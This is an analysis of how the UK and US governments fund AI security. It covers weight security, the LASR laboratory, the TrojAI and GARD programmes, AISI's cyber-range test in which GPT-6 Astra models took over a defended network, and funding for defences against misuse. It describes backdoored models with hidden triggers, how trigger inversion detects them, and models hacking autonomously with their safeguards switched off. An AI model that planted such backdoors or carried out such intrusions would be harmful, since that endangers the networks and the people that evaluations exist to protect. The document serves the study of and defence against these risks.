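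CrowdStrike (2026), which sells cybersecurity software, also replied. Security companies and their industry bodies know the technology well, but they gain from more spending on it, so their replies are weak evidence of how much to spend.

The call was not a funding competition. The UK government promised to use the replies to refine its research priorities and shape technical pilots, including structured comparisons of different approaches in a controlled environment. It said it might publish a short summary of the replies without naming who had said what. In May 2026, the call's web page showed no update since January, and the government does not appear to have published a summary, pilot results or a budget since then. There are good reasons to keep some details of weight security secret, but without even a total budget, outsiders cannot judge whether taxpayers are funding a few studies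 or a large engineering effort, or whether developers are sharing the cost.

DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, includes an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme to help turn research into commercial products. One focus is memory security, where Britain has developed a technology called CHERI. Programs use addresses to find data in a computer's memory, and a common kind of attack makes a program read beyond the data it should see. With CHERI, each address carries limits on what it can reach, and the processor blocks any attempt to go beyond them. This would help when approved software contains a flaw. In December the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab under the same programme. The organisation lowRISC will run it, so taxpayers are funding building work done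 by a body outside government.

The plan's description of the £18 million scheme does not mention the secure AI infrastructure programme. The scheme's purpose is partly industrial, as it belongs to a £1.1 billion package of public and private investment meant to build up British chip companies. DSIT argues that markets alone are unlikely to turn the country's research strengths into large businesses. This justification differs from the one about harm to outsiders, and would still apply if developers paid for all their own security.

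The government could become a customer under the same plan, which includes a £750 million public supercomputer, with £400 million of that set aside for specialised chips. The plan says the government can use its purchasing to set expectations for security as well as performance. If the government required strong attestation on that machine, taxpayers would pay to protect a computer that publicly funded researchers use. Suppliers could then sell the same product to private developers at full price.

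Two announcements in October 2026 were closely related to this subject. HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Some of it could go to weight security, since AISI is a partner in the programme, but HM Treasury did not say so. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised details "in the coming months" of support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed and tested. Attestation could help with this too, because it can link test results to the exact weights a company later deploys.

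### A laboratory meant to attract private money

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. The initial £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). The partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the University of Oxford, where five departments took on a first group of ten doctoral students. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes the funding model as "catalytic", meaning that the government pays first and expects substantial contributions from industry to follow.

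When a member of Parliament asked how that investment would work, Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that the laboratory was at an early stage and designed to "facilitate industry investment", but gave no target (*Laboratory for AI Security Research*, 2024). He added that most of its work would be classified. This weakens one common argument for public research, that anyone can use the results. Classified work can still protect the public through the agencies that use it, but start-ups cannot build on findings they are not allowed to see, and investors cannot easily judge them.

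The laboratory's unclassified work is more commercial. Plexal, a London innovation company, manages its dealings with industry, and the network equipment maker Cisco became its first technology partner in 2025. The two companies invited small British firms to apply by January 2026 for an eight-week scheme on the security of AI supply chains, meaning the models, data and software that organisations get from others. The scheme offered commercial advice from Plexal, technical advice from Cisco, and access to funding and tools.

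Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names the three firms chosen. Tikos Technologies traces the activity inside a model to find weaknesses. Secure Agentics makes a system that monitors AI agents and intervenes when they behave in unintended ways. Mind Foundry, which came out of the University of Oxford, turns sensor data into information for defence and security users. These firms sell to organisations that use AI, so if they succeed, customers will eventually pay for the tools.

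Cisco and the government sponsored the scheme jointly, so the laboratory has attracted at least one large company. Cisco lists "investment alignment" among its contributions, but Plexal has not said in its announcements how much Cisco is paying. Working out how much new money the public funding attracted requires that figure and an estimate of what Cisco would have spent anyway. Suppose private partners put £4 million into the laboratory's work but would have spent £3 million on similar research without it. The government's £8.22 million would then have attracted only £1 million of new money, or about 12p for each public pound.

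Critics of public funding usually want the companies that train the most powerful models to pay for the risks they create. A contribution from Cisco saves taxpayers money but does not make those companies pay. Cisco sells security products and can hope to earn its money back from them.

### American work on tampered and deceived models

A protected deployment can attest that a server is running the approved model, but it cannot detect tampering that happened before someone approved the weights. An attacker who corrupts the training data may plant a Trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a vision model might read every road sign correctly unless the sign has a particular sticker on it.

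IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect AI models containing Trojans. The standards agency NIST prepared large sets of models, some with Trojans and some without. Research teams submitted software to tell them apart, and NIST tested it on models the teams had not seen. The software estimated the probability that each model contained a Trojan, and the scoring heavily penalised confident mistakes.

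One method, weight analysis, looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean models and those of tampered ones. Another, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Given ordinary inputs $x$ and a suspicious answer $t$, the software searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ give that answer:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert$$

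The first term measures how far the model is from answering $t$, the second measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Making a clean model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures usually takes a large change. If one tiny change works on nearly all of them, the model may have a Trojan. The search is harder for language models, because a trigger could be almost any phrase and the harmful behaviour could be a long piece of text. A good score on the programme's tests did not guarantee that a detector would catch a real attacker's Trojan, because NIST's staff had made the test Trojans and an attacker might design one to evade known detectors.

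DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed a related problem in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. In this kind of attack, the attacker alters the model's input rather than the model itself, for instance with a printed patch that makes a camera system miss an object. The researchers released a test platform called Armory and helped extend the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences that IBM first published in 2018. Companies can use both for free.

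Although the toolbox is free, a company may download it for an experiment and never use it to protect a product. Tools designed around image recognition also do not directly protect a language model's weights. The toolbox is only partly an example of public funding, because a private company started it before the public programme extended it.

DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) tests military AI systems by attacking them in realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. Public funding is easy to justify here because the armed forces use these systems and are paying to check their own equipment. The same argument covers TrojAI and GARD to the extent that intelligence agencies and the military needed the results for models they used themselves. It does not justify public funding for the everyday security of a commercial chatbot.

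### Open models with nobody obvious to bill

Researchers in fields from medicine to astronomy often download free open-weight models from public sites such as Hugging Face and adapt them with their own data. A model might accidentally leak patients' records, contain a backdoor, or obey malicious instructions hidden in a prompt and send unpublished research to an outsider. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded Indiana University $1.18 million to make scientists' use of these models safer, according to Darth Sahara's article *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (2026) for the Russian technology site iXBT.

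The team, led by Sagar Samtani, will first identify the open models scientists use most and those models' weaknesses. It will then build AI tools that help researchers judge the risks, choose safer models and produce patches for the flaws. It plans to test its work with Jetstream2, a cloud computing service that the foundation provides for hundreds of federally funded research projects. Specialists from OmniSOC, a security centre shared by universities, are also taking part.

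It would be hard to charge a developer for this work. Some open-weight models come from rich companies, but others come from universities or volunteers, and a model on a public site may be a modified version of someone else's. The original developer may earn nothing from the scientists who use the model and have no contact with them. A flaw could also have entered after the model's release. An industry levy could still raise the money, but the companies paying it would be covering risks from models they did not make.

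The science foundation has a direct interest in the result because it pays for much of the research that a bad model could expose and for the computers on which many of the models run. The award subsidizes the people who publish open models, but it is also spending on the foundation's own security. If a hundred laboratories each checked the same popular model, they would repeat one another's work, so a shared check can save public money even if no developer contributes.

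## Public funding of tests that detect dangerous models

Most leading AI companies keep their models under their own control and sell access to them, so a government that tests one of these models knows which company it could bill. AISI tests models at British taxpayers' expense rather than billing the developers, and in 2026 the US government set up voluntary tests of its own. Such tests can give both the developer and the public an early warning. How much each benefits depends on what the government tests and what people do with the results.

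### How a government evaluation works

Government testers need access to a model, and AISI relies on developers agreeing to provide it before release. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that developers give the institute early access because they respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could withdraw that access if it came to dislike the results.

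The two sides also have to agree on which version of the model to test. Testing the version on sale, with its filters and trained refusals, shows roughly what an ordinary customer could do. Testing a version without those safeguards shows what the model is capable of, which matters more if somebody steals the weights or gets around the filters.

The testers then choose a threat. Governments have an advantage here because their security agencies know which attacks would do the most damage. The choice also affects who can use the results. OpenAI, the American developer of the GPT models, has internal safety rules with a top category for hacking ability, called "Critical". One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI can use a test that matches this definition to check whether its model has reached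 the category, and ministers can use the result to judge how serious the threat is.

Building the test is the slow part. A common type of hacking test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are easy to mark, but a real attacker has to get through a whole network, choosing among many possible steps and recovering from mistakes. AISI has therefore moved towards simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A member of the institute's staff discussed the limits of the puzzles, and why there are fewer suitable ranges than testers would like, in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. AISI would have had less reason to commission a range if private suppliers had already been selling the right kind.

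AISI has had outside help building cyber ranges. SpecterOps (2026), an American security company that makes ranges for training human professionals, quotes AISI thanking it for its "expertise in designing and building the cyber ranges" used in some of the institute's research.

To run the test, the staff connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the output. They give it a goal and let it work without help until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or computing. They repeat this several times because a model may take a different approach on each attempt.

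The results go to ministers and to the developer, which can add safeguards or delay the release. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded AISI's parent department, DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such reorganisations take twelve months, during which developers produce about three generations of leading models.

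The table shows who pays for each step of a British test.

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Giving access to the model | Developer | Developer |
| Choosing the threat | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | Taxpayers |
| Building the test | AISI and contractors | Taxpayers |
| Running the test | AISI | Taxpayers for the staff, and either side for the computing |
| Reporting the results | AISI | Taxpayers |
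| Acting on the results | The developer, and anyone with a network to defend | Each pays its own costs |

Giving testers access takes some of the developer's engineers' time. If the tests delay a release, the lost sales could cost the developer far more, which gives it a reason to prefer testers who work fast.

### The test on a well-defended network

The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. In April, Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network. The designers had deliberately left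 a way into that network, but not into Zero Energy.

Each model started with a computer on the network but no passwords. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
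|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

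Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of twelve successes in a row is $p^{12}$. Setting that chance at 5% gives

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would therefore have been unlikely to produce this result. A hundred successes in a hundred runs would raise that threshold to 97%, and would cost only $16,800 at $168 a run. But the difference hardly matters for deciding whether to release a model, because both rates are alarming.

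GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also useful evidence. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, but a model that OpenAI had released only in July did not complete it. This failure is less conclusive than the successes because AISI accepts that Sol might have completed the range with more time or different instructions.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in real life. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protections, but nobody was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a report for Help Net Security, that the machines lacked recent security updates and that AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models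 more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an earlier attacker had broken in. AISI plans to have two separate starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

Other features may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer weaknesses to find. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results.

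AISI's test with the safeguards off is a reasonable preview of what attackers may soon be able to download, although people are most likely to dismiss the result because the public cannot buy the version tested. Another AISI study found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and its users will be able to remove its safeguards. The gap might not hold for a task as long as Zero Energy.

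### Cheap runs and expensive tests

Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs cost about $4,700 in total. These sums are so small that it matters little who pays for the computing, and the main expense is people.

AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy can only be costed roughly. Suppose ten people worked on it full time and each cost £100,000 a year, including overheads. The range would then have cost about £417,000, or $560,000, which is 280 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. If *F* is the cost of building a test, *m* the number of models that take it, *k* the number of runs for each and *c* the cost of a run, the average cost of testing a model is

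$$C = \frac{F}{m} + kc$$

With the invented $560,000 for *F* and twelve runs per model at $168 each, the average cost per model is about $189,000 for the three models tested so far. If thirty models were tested, the average would fall to about $21,000. This is a good reason for one body to build a test and use it on every developer's models, whether that body is a government institute or a private firm, and regardless of who pays.

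The saving depends on how long the test stays useful. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI can still use the range to check whether the next model is faster or cheaper, and it plans to try other companies' models on it. But it can no longer use the range to find the limit of what the best models can do, so it has to pay for a harder one. A testing institute's budget therefore has to rise as models become more capable, even if the number of models stays the same.

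Keeping a test secret also makes it useful for longer. A developer could train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, started the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will grade models on data that nobody else has.

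Tools for running tests do not wear out in this way, and AISI gives some of them away. The best known is Inspect, a software framework released in 2024. A test written in Inspect has three separate parts: a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, which may include tools such as a web browser, and a method of scoring the answers. This separation lets a researcher give the same test to a rival model by changing one setting. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has replaced its own software with Inspect. Inspect saves developers some money too, but it also helps the outsiders who check their work, because without it every small group of testers would have to write much the same program before it could start.

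### What British taxpayers spend

AISI had a budget of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) then planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, about 9% less, and described this as enough "to maintain current operations". The government had already announced this total of £240 million in its June 2025 Spending Review, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* covered, so it is not additional funding.

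The extra £120 million (about $161 million at the time) announced in October 2026 changed that plan, though HM Treasury did not say which years it would cover. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum on 28 October as part of a wider package, which also included a separate £40 million unit to deal with AI agents that escape control.

The effect of the money depends heavily on the years it covers, which are not stated. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget, but the institute would then have to shrink again, making it hard to keep skilled staff.

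Either amount is tiny by the industry's standards. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the leading global companies are spending about £500 billion on AI this year. AISI's £60 million is 12p for every £1,000 of that. The companies could plainly afford to cover it, though that does not settle whether they should.

### What American taxpayers spend

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. For the 2026 financial year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instruction that "up to $10,000,000" of this should go to work through CAISI. Even the full $10 million would be only about an eighth of AISI's £60 million.

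A bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law would also allow it more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's work and proposed $100 million a year, more than AISI's planned £60 million. He later withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

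An authorisation of this kind only permits spending, and the money comes from the yearly appropriations bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that the committee wants NIST and other science agencies to support. In April, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee, asking for more than the 2026 amounts for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Workday, which sells business software, and a software industry trade association. Companies that build products on other firms' models have good reason to want those models tested independently, and a publicly funded centre would do it without charging them.

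The government's testing duties have meanwhile grown. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the framework was ready by its deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. The tests happen before a model's wide release, and developers can decline them. Developers with worrying models may be the most likely to decline, so voluntary tests could make the industry look safer than mandatory ones would.

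Congress set the 2026 budget in January, five months before that order. If CAISI must run the new tests within its original $10 million, it will have to drop other work or test less thoroughly.

Free government testing is also easy to cut. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ended six kinds of free security assessment for companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids. The head of an industry coalition blamed "severe budget cuts", according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). The companies face the same attackers as before, but must now pay for such checks or go without.

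### A subsidy to developers or a check for the public

Whether a free test subsidises a developer depends on what the developer would have done without it. AISI saved OpenAI money if OpenAI would otherwise have paid a private company for an equally good test. If OpenAI would have gone without the test, it saved nothing, and taxpayers paid for information that nobody would otherwise have had.

OpenAI did have other evidence. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the results of its own preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" class. A public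 test that only repeated this work would mostly be a subsidy.

AISI's Zero Energy test seems to have added information that Irregular's results did not provide. Irregular's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra had improved a great deal but still failed at most hard tasks. In AISI's test, the same model got through an entire well-defended network in every completed run. The two tests measured different abilities, and AISI's is closer to what a company's security team needs to know.

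When a government pays for something that a company would have bought anyway, economists call it crowding out. Suppose AISI spent another £10 million on cyber tests and developers responded by cutting £4 million from theirs. Total spending on testing would rise by only £6 million, and 40p of every extra public pound would be a subsidy to developers. Public tests could also lead developers to test more, to avoid being embarrassed by AISI. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research on average, but that figure covers all kinds of research and is a poor guide to testing. The most direct evidence would be developers' own spending on evaluations. They would need to publish it by threat and by year, so that researchers could compare threats that AISI tests with those it does not.

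A second kind of evidence is whether the results change a developer's decisions. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and on 17 November OpenAI published a safety document that rated the model Critical. According to Thesis9, the company told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. The timing is consistent with AISI having influenced the launch, but OpenAI may already have decided on these measures, since its own tests of the earlier model had given similar results. A dated record of the safeguards that OpenAI planned before 10 November would help to show whether AISI's tests changed its plans.

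Published test results can help organisations other than the developer. After AISI published its findings, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. A hospital that improves its defences because of that advice benefits from the test, even if it has never bought anything from OpenAI. A private report to the developer would not have had this effect, so publication is one of the better signs that the public benefits from the testing it pays for.

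AISI's work on open-weight models is the clearest case for public funding. AISI did not need the developers' permission, because anyone can download the models, and the finding did little to benefit them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Companies that sell closed models might gain from such a study if governments respond by restricting their free competitors, but they had no obvious reason to pay for it.

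On this evidence, AISI's cyber testing looks more like a check for the public than a subsidy for developers, though part of it probably saves them money. This judgment could change if AISI stopped publishing unwelcome results, or if developers started to rely on it for routine tests they could easily buy.

Even when a test mainly serves the public, a government could choose the threat, run the test and charge the developer instead of using general taxation. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access, and developers that can refuse a free test can more easily refuse one they have to pay for. Charging would therefore probably require a law that makes the tests compulsory.

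## Public funding of defences against misuse

When a test shows that a model would help an attacker, the developer can add safeguards inside its product, such as filters, customer checks and account closures. Other defences work outside the product and protect what an attacker might target. Health agencies watch for disease outbreaks, programmers fix software flaws, and newsrooms check whether videos are fake. In October 2026 the British government announced £295 million for such outside defences against biological and cyber threats, more than twice the £120 million it promised AISI in the same package.

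### Why outside defences are hard to bill to one developer

A filter protects only one developer's model. The developer decides how the filter works, and its running cost rises with the model's traffic, so a government that wanted developers to pay for filters would know which one to charge. But a criminal blocked by the filter can try a rival's model, download an open-weight one, or use a method that doesn't need AI.

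A vaccine works against all of those routes, and against natural outbreaks too. That is a good reason to buy it, but it makes the bill hard to divide. Suppose a system for spotting outbreaks prevents £1 billion of expected harm: £900 million from natural disease and laboratory accidents, and £100 million from attacks planned with AI's help. If five developers' models contribute equally to those attacks, each developer accounts for 2% of the benefit. In general, developer $j$'s share of the cost would be

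$$s_j = \frac{h_j}{H}$$

where $h_j$ is the harm the system prevents from misuse of that developer's models, and $H$ is all the harm it prevents.

Nobody can reliably measure $h_j$ for attacks that have not happened, and measuring it can be difficult even afterwards. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack in February by somebody with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker got into devices using passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so their owners share some of the responsibility with the AI companies.

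Governments could charge the whole AI industry for the extra risk that AI creates, which would avoid the need to trace individual attacks. If a country would sensibly spend £100 million a year on disease surveillance without AI, and £130 million with it, then AI accounts for the extra £30 million. Someone would still have to estimate both figures, and AI companies would have a strong interest in a low estimate of the difference.

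The British government was paying for biological defence before it planned an AI laboratory. Its national biological security strategy dates from 2023. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* for the year to July 2026 lists the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory at Harwell and new investment in a network of biosecurity centres. If AI developers had to pay for all of this, they would be paying for risks that existed before their products.

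### The British package of October 2026

HM Treasury announced the package on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters report, put the total at about £600 million. The items with a stated price add up to £621 million, excluding the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised.

| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
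|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Outside defence |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Outside defence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Outside defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Outside defence, with some industrial policy |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing and research |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Industrial policy |
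| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | Industrial policy |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Industrial policy |
| Regional mayors' AI work | £30 million | Local growth |
| Research on AI's economic effects | £23 million | Economic policy |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | £15 million | Public services |

About two-thirds of the money, £415 million, is for security. Most of that pays for safety tools, but the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures is closer to ordinary public health spending, since a treatment for a dangerous pathogen is useful whether or not AI was involved in the outbreak. The Sovereign AI Fund's new money is for British companies that use AI in robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing, which may be a good investment but is not a defence against misuse.

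A single item can also serve both purposes. HM Treasury says the National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026), published by the news site The Next Web, highlights a remark by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that Britain cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas. The Chancellor named backing British business among the Budget's main aims at the start of the *Budget 2026 speech* (Healey, 2026). A government with that aim might choose a British supplier over a foreign one with a better product.

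By Budget day the total had grown. Chapman (2026), in *UK Budget 2026*, reported £700 million of AI investment for security and "sovereignty", alongside priority grid connections for critical data centres. Koopman also gave a total of more than £700 million, covering both AI safety and British technology firms. That figure overstates Britain's spending on AI safety because it includes training for chip designers and investments in robotics companies.

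The cyber money will buy AI tools for networks outside government as well as the government's own. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to strengthen defences, and officials will plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try new products. The vulnerability centre will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. According to the Cabinet Office, two earlier pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. That count is encouraging, but it does not measure how many of the weaknesses an attacker could have used.

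When the government repairs its own computers, it is maintaining its own property, and AI developers have no obvious duty to pay. A power company or bank, however, benefits directly from a free check of its network and could afford to buy one, so the best alternative to taxpayer funding may be for the company to pay, rather than an AI developer.

The whole $800 million package would add less than 7% to the operating expenses of one developer, Anthropic, which Dunya News reports were more than $12 billion last year.

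### What £200 million of credits is worth

The Cabinet Office says the AI Biosecurity Lab is backed by up to £300 million. Only the government's £100 million is cash. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. The Next Web's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) distinguishes these contributions from cash.

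Credits are prepaid allowances for using a company's models, so the laboratory cannot use them to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. They may also cost the developer much less than their face value. If £1 of credit costs a developer 40p in chips and electricity, £200 million of credits costs the two companies £80 million, and their share of the laboratory's funding falls from two-thirds to 44%. Credits cost a developer more if its computers are already running at full capacity, because they displace use that customers would have paid for.

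The credits are worth less to the laboratory than their face value of £200 million. Suppose it would have spent £20 million on AI models without the gift. The credits free that £20 million for staff and equipment. The remaining £180 million in credits pays for computing that the laboratory would not have bought at full price, so it is worth less than £180 million to its scientists, and they may never use some of it.

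Access to the models may be the more valuable part of the gift. Vaccine researchers ask detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and filters built to stop weapons work can block those questions too. A vetted laboratory with special access can get answers that ordinary customers cannot buy. The companies also benefit, because scientists who build their methods around one company's models may become paying customers when the credits run out.

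The laboratory will have other suppliers, which should make it less dependent on those two. The Cabinet Office says Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide its AI models for biology. A yearly account of how many credits the laboratory used, and at what price, would show how much of the promised £200 million the developers had contributed.

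### Smaller British grants

Smaller schemes pay for research that could lead to new defences. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for Systemic Safety Grants, which AISI runs to study how hospitals, power grids and other parts of society can withstand harm from AI. The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. AISI's Challenge Fund also offers up to £200,000 per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund's total at £5 million, for research on subjects that include preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

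The state also runs competitions to fund defences against particular threats. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* offered up to £2 million for new ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks, with entries due by June 2026. The money came from the Integrated Security Fund, which also paid for the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, a £200,000 grant pays for two researchers for a year. They could write a paper or build a prototype, but they could not install the prototype across a health service and keep it running. A government that wants working defences from these grants therefore has to plan for a much larger second payment, from its own budget or from another funder.

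Safeguarded AI is a larger bet on a more distant result. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, gave the programme £59 million. The aim is to let people use a powerful AI system for a defined job, such as balancing a power grid, with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. Engineers first write a model of the grid, *M*, and a precise description of what counts as harm. The AI system then proposes a plan, $\pi$, together with a proof that

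$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

The proof must show that the chance of harm under the plan is no greater than a small limit, $\varepsilon$, which people choose in advance. A simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the plan if the proof fails. Nobody needs to understand the AI system itself, because the guarantee depends only on the gatekeeper, the model of the grid and the description of harm. A mistake in the model of the grid could still let through a dangerous plan with a valid proof.

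The programme has supported CatColab, free software from the Topos Institute for building formal models collaboratively. CatColab is a component of the plan but does not itself protect a power grid. Safeguarded AI is also less clearly a defence against misuse than a vaccine is, because its gatekeeper would sit inside the system that uses the AI and would block an unsafe action whether a criminal or a faulty model had caused it.

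### Finding and repairing software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge provides much firmer numbers, because its organisers knew where many of the flaws were. DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Such a system can feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, while a language model suggests which parts of the code to target. Once the system has an input that triggers a flaw, it writes a repair, confirms that the input no longer triggers the flaw, and runs the program's usual tests to check that nothing else has broken.

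For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied repairs for 11 of them.

The average cost of a task was about $152. Each task was a piece of software, or a change to one, for a system to examine, so each successful repair cost more. Building the systems cost far more. DARPA and ARPA-H awarded $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, including $4 million for the winner, Team Atlanta. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in model credits, a combined total of less than 4% of the prize money.

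The finalists agreed to release their systems as free software. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to reward teams for putting them to use on critical infrastructure.

Charging an AI developer for all of this work would be odd, because the flaws existed before its models did. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who could not pay for it. Companies that build commercial products on that software are better placed to contribute. AI developers are partly responsible for the urgency, though, because their models make old flaws easier to find and exploit.

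These results are already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. A little over a year after the final, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. The US National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that such progress will favour attackers at first, because it cuts the time, skill and effort an attack requires.

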